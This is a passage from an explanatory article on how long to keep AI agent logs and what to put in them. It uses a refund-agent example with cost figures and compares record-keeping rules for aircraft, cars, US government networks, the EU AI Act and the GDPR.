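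If incidents take an average of 20 days to discover, a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy before 22% of them were discovered. Providers also keep these logs for their own monitoring, so the shop should not count on them as a backup.

Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it would require 30-day retention for all traffic on its Mythos-class models, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, an online discussion. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes and not to train new models. One commenter objected that for a coding agent, "all traffic" could include a customer's entire codebase. OpenAI kept the zero data retention option in 2026, and its *our commitment to zero data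 retention* describes plans for a system called Private Safety Processing. Even under this option, OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for review and reporting.

Records of agent sessions can last much longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, remain until the customer deletes them. For its compliance service, Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines. It keeps them for six years by default, though organizations can set a different period. If the refund shop kept its tool records for six years, holding them would cost about $24,200 a year, more than the $18,000 the records are worth. The law may require some businesses to keep records that long, but others have reason to check such defaults.

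### Keeping riskier runs longer

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. The retention rule supports this. The chance that a refund request is an incident is about 1 in 500,000 before any complaint. If a complaint raises that chance to 1 in 20, a record worth $48,000 in an investigation has an expected value of $2,400, far more than the cost of keeping it until the shop has settled the matter.

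They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, even without a reported incident. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases from users' accounts, or view content about weapons. Under the retention rule, logs from a run with ten times the usual risk should be kept about 46 days longer when the average discovery delay is 20 days. The extension should be longer if incidents in that setting also take longer to discover.

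But riskier runs often contain more sensitive data. If all injections come through parcel-tracking pages, the 5% of requests that involve those pages have 20 times the average injection risk. They also account for all the privacy harm from storing page copies, so their privacy harm per request is 20 times the average too. These effects cancel out, so the best retention period for the copies is still about 136 days.

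## How required records were chosen for aircraft, cars and AI systems

Regulators also have to choose records before anyone knows what will go wrong, but they choose for a whole industry. US rules for flight recorders, car crash recorders and government computers come with published reasons, so readers can check how far anyone estimated the records' value. Operators then have to decide what else to log, given the records the law already requires.

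### Aircraft

United Airlines Flight 585 crashed in Colorado in 1991, and USAir Flight 427 crashed in Pennsylvania in 1994. Both were Boeing 737s with flight recorders, but neither recorder captured enough about the airplane's motion and control surfaces, including the rudder, for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine a probable cause. In February 1995, the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require every 737 to record its sideways acceleration, the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the main control surfaces by the end of that year.

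The FAA rejected the deadline because it would have grounded many airplanes, but it widened the list for most of the US fleet. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) set the number of parameters, or separate measurements, by the airplane's age and equipment:

| Airplane | Parameters before | Parameters after |
|---|---|---|
| Built by October 1991, no data acquisition unit | 11 | 17 or 18 |
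| Built by October 1991, with a unit | 17 | 17 to 22 |
| Built after October 1991, with a unit | Up to 29 | 34 |
| Newly built, three years after the rule | 29 | 57 |
| Newly built, five years after the rule | 29 | 88 |

The NTSB wanted older airplanes to get a data acquisition unit, which collects sensor signals for the recorder, but the FAA did not think the gain justified another $50,000 per airplane. The total would have been about $96 million for the 1,929 airplanes in the first row. The FAA was judging marginal value, although it did not use a formula.

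The FAA put the cost of the upgrades at $316.3 million, discounted, over four years. It called some benefits, such as more detailed data on accidents, "non-measurable". For the other benefits, it looked at incidents involving airplanes that already had better recorders, and estimated that the rule could prevent up to 1.43 accidents and save up to 143 lives over 20 years.

That is close to an estimate of the value of information, and a break-even calculation can complete it. Dividing the cost by 143 lives gives $2.2 million per life. Spreading the lives evenly over the 20 years and discounting them at 7% a year raises the figure to about $4.2 million. Both figures treat the FAA's upper estimate as the expected one. They also leave out the cost of acting on what investigators learn, which the FAA acknowledged could be considerable. A record's value is what remains after subtracting that cost,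 so leaving it out makes the rule look cheaper than it was.

The FAA doesn't seem to have based its decision on the estimate. When regional airlines objected that nobody had shown the rule would reduce accidents, the FAA conceded that the immediate benefits might not be obvious and pointed to the NTSB's need for better evidence. The two crashes largely determined what went on the list, and cost determined how much of the list each airplane had to record.

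In 1999, the NTSB concluded that Flight 427's rudder had most likely moved the opposite way from the pilots' command. It did so without the missing measurements, but the investigation took more than four years. The measurements would have been valuable mainly for shortening the investigation, because other 737s were still flying with the same rudder design.

The FAA has since changed the requirements several times. Its *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) added parameters for 737s built after August 18, 2000. *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) banned filtering some sensor signals before recording unless the airline can show that the original data can be accurately reconstructed. Blackwell's theorem supports that exception because a filtered signal, though a garbling of the original, is as useful as the original for every decision if the filter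 can be reversed.

Flight recorders overwrite data after 25 hours, which works because people notice a crash at once. The refund agent's operator takes 20 days on average to discover an incident, so 25 hours would be too short.

### Cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, in a crash. In 2015, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to study how long these recordings should be and to set the length. In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* extended the recordings from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10. Each measurement would then have 200 readings instead of 10.

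The reasoning is based on a study that NHTSA published in 2022. Five seconds of recording covered less than 1% of the total time of intersection events, while 20 seconds would capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including rolling stops and running a red light. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The higher sampling rate would capture events that readings half a second apart can miss, such as a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

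NHTSA therefore estimated what the recordings would show, much as the shop does with staged failures. It did not estimate the value of that information, because it could not work out how many of the lives saved by future safety measures to credit to better crash data. It estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, or $13 million to $34 million a year.

The regulator could have done a break-even calculation here too. If saving a life is worth $10 million (an illustrative figure), the rule would justify the higher cost by saving between three and four lives a year. Nearly 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023, so the rule would need to prevent about one in 12,000 of those deaths. A regulator can judge whether that is plausible without knowing exactly which improvements the data will lead to.

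The longer recordings are still not compulsory. The original deadline was September 2027, but manufacturers objected that recorders would need more than extra memory. A recorder holds recent data in temporary memory and has to save it even if the crash cuts the power, so saving 20 seconds may require larger backup capacitors and a new circuit board. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) kept the requirements but delayed them. They will apply to 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031. Smaller manufacturers have until 2032 or 2033.

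NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry $36 million to $90 million, but it had no dollar figure for the information lost. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that the update needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA's strongest reason for the delay was that the rule applies only to cars that have a recorder. A manufacturer that couldn't meet the deadline could switch its recorders off, and investigators would then have no data from those cars.

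### Government computers

In 2020, US agencies discovered that attackers had entered their networks through updates to SolarWinds software, about nine months after the first tainted updates went out. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responded with a detailed list of required logs, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), known as M-21-31. It ranked log types from 0 (most useful for detecting threats) to 3 (least useful). Agencies had one year to collect everything at level 0 and two years for the rest.

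The ranking determined the order in which agencies had to add logs but had little effect on how long they had to keep them. Agencies had to keep both records of account changes (level 0) and results of vulnerability scans (level 1) in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper "cold" storage for another 18. The main exception was full copies of network traffic, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours, presumably because of the volume.

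A ranking of this kind orders log types but doesn't show how much each is worth or how much the second adds to the first, so it can't show when to stop adding logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, which covers logs sent to security analysis software, also weighs each source's analytical value against its volume. It notes that the volume of firewall logs may overshadow their importance.

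Most agencies missed OMB's deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 of them in August 2023. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), three had reached the top tier, three were at the basic tier and 17 were at the bottom, rated "not effective". The scoring exaggerated the failure somewhat, because an agency stayed at the bottom until all its systems met the basic requirements. One agency rated "not effective" had completed 98% of those requirements.

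The obstacles were mostly practical. GAO found that 17 agencies cited funding or resource constraints, 17 needed more storage, and 12 had gaps in technology or complicated older systems. One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70 to comply. At Amazon's list price of $0.50 per GB for log ingestion, the extra 63 terabytes a day would cost about $11.5 million a year. A large agency could negotiate a lower price, but these costs still matter much more at this scale than they do for the refund shop.

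OMB withdrew M-21-31 in May 2026, when all 19 of GAO's recommendations for complying with it were still open. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) criticized the old rule for making agencies keep vast quantities of data "without clear utility". Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least one year. A nine-month delay like the one after SolarWinds would fall within that year, but investigators would have to restore the oldest logs before searching them.

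The new memorandum also replaces most of the list of log types with a list of what logs must make possible. For example, agencies must be able to determine who performed an operation, what changed a user's privileges, how an attacker got in, and how much data an incident affected. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on meeting these requirements. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, every decision about what to collect and how long to keep it should trace back to a concrete question someone will need to answer during an incident.

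This is much closer to value of information reasoning, although it still doesn't assign a value to the answers. Agencies have 320 days from the guidance to reach the "Advanced" level, so it is too early to know whether they will comply. OMB requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months, but an agency can reach the "Advanced" level with three.

### AI systems in the European Union

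The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It mostly specifies the purposes of the logs rather than the fields they must contain. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organization using it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who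 verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to keep the logs they each control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

The Act gives no estimate of what these logs are worth or of how long harm usually stays hidden. Whether six months is long enough depends on the system. With the refund shop's discovery delays, nearly all incidents would be discovered within six months. If delays followed the same exponential pattern but averaged six months, only 63% would. Bias in a hiring system could easily take that long to notice, because each rejected applicant sees only one decision.

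The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates in the 2024 version may therefore be outdated, so the current consolidated text is the safer source for operators.

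A major reason for the proposed delay was that the European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for technical standards. These standards are supposed to turn general duties into specific requirements, and a company that follows an officially recognized one can presume it meets the duties the standard covers. International standards bodies have also been drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Until an official standard settles the details, an operator has to decide which tool inputs, permissions or pages it needs to log to meet the purposes in Article 12.

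### Choosing the rest of the log

A duty to record particular signals is easy to add to the selection problem. Write *R* for the required set and *S* for the optional signals. The operator pays for *R* first, then chooses *S* to maximize the value it adds:

*F(R* + *S)* − *F(R)*, with the cost of *S* at most *B* − cost of *R*

If *F* has diminishing returns, so does this new function, because it measures the same marginal values with *R* already in the log. The guarantees for greedy selection therefore apply to the value added beyond the required set.

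Suppose a rule, invented for this example, required the refund shop to keep the agent's written reasoning. Under the earlier illustrative figures, keeping it costs $5,000 of the $10,000 budget, and using it to detect wrong arguments and changed settings is worth $14,000 a year.

| Optional signal | Cost | Value added to an empty log | Value added to the required reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | $5,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 |
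| Copies of retrieved pages | $4,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Software version and settings | $1,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Permissions | $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The shop should now add the page copies, which brings the log's total value to $24,000 and its cost to $9,000, a net value of $15,000. Without the duty, its best log was worth $28,000 and cost $8,000, a net value of $20,000, so the duty costs the shop $5,000 a year. The page copies, which the shop had left out before, are now the best addition. The version and settings, which it had chosen first, now add nothing. If the shop kept its old log and added the required record, it would spend $13,000 and gain no value from the extra $5,000.

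The duty also makes a larger budget worthwhile. With another $1,000, the shop could afford permissions as well and get back to $28,000.

A rule that requires someone to be able to answer a question can cost much less than one that requires a certain field in the log. Suppose the rule instead required the shop to be able to tell when the agent had sent a tool the wrong arguments. The shop could tell this as well from the tool records as from the reasoning, and its best log already included the tool records, so the rule would add no cost. This is a good argument for rules like OMB's new memorandum and Article 12. However, they are harder to audit, because an auditor can easily check whether a log contains a certain field but needs something like a staged failure to check whether the log is enough to answer a question.

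Minimum retention periods work similarly. The shop's tool records have the highest net value, $16,800 a year, when they are kept for about 88 days. A six-month minimum would reduce that to $16,000. The 30 months that M-21-31 required would reduce it to about $7,900, because the records would be a privacy risk for much longer and reveal almost no further incidents.

### The limit set by data protection law

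Data protection law, by contrast, limits what personal data a log can hold and for how long. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimization. The article also forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires.

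This limit is separate from the expected privacy loss that the shop already counts as a cost. The shop can justify a record whose value exceeds its cost, but it can't justify an unlawful record, however much money it would save. Before choosing what to log, the shop should remove unlawful records from the candidates or replace them with versions that contain less personal data.

A record's marginal value can help show whether it is necessary. If the tool records already reveal every cause that the written reasoning would, the shop will struggle to explain why it also needs customers' details in the reasoning. But a record that adds some value may still be unnecessary if a redacted version would add nearly as much.

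Broad records kept for causes nobody has foreseen are the hardest to justify, because the GDPR requires a specified purpose and "it might be useful one day" is not specific. The shop could store full policy pages, which contain no customer data, and keep records of customers' messages only for identified uses such as resolving disputes.

A legal duty to log can be a lawful reason to process personal data, but only as far as the duty makes the processing necessary. An operator required to log "events" for the purposes in Article 12 can't assume that the duty covers the full text of every conversation. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, so an operator may have to delete some personal details earlier while keeping the rest of the trace.
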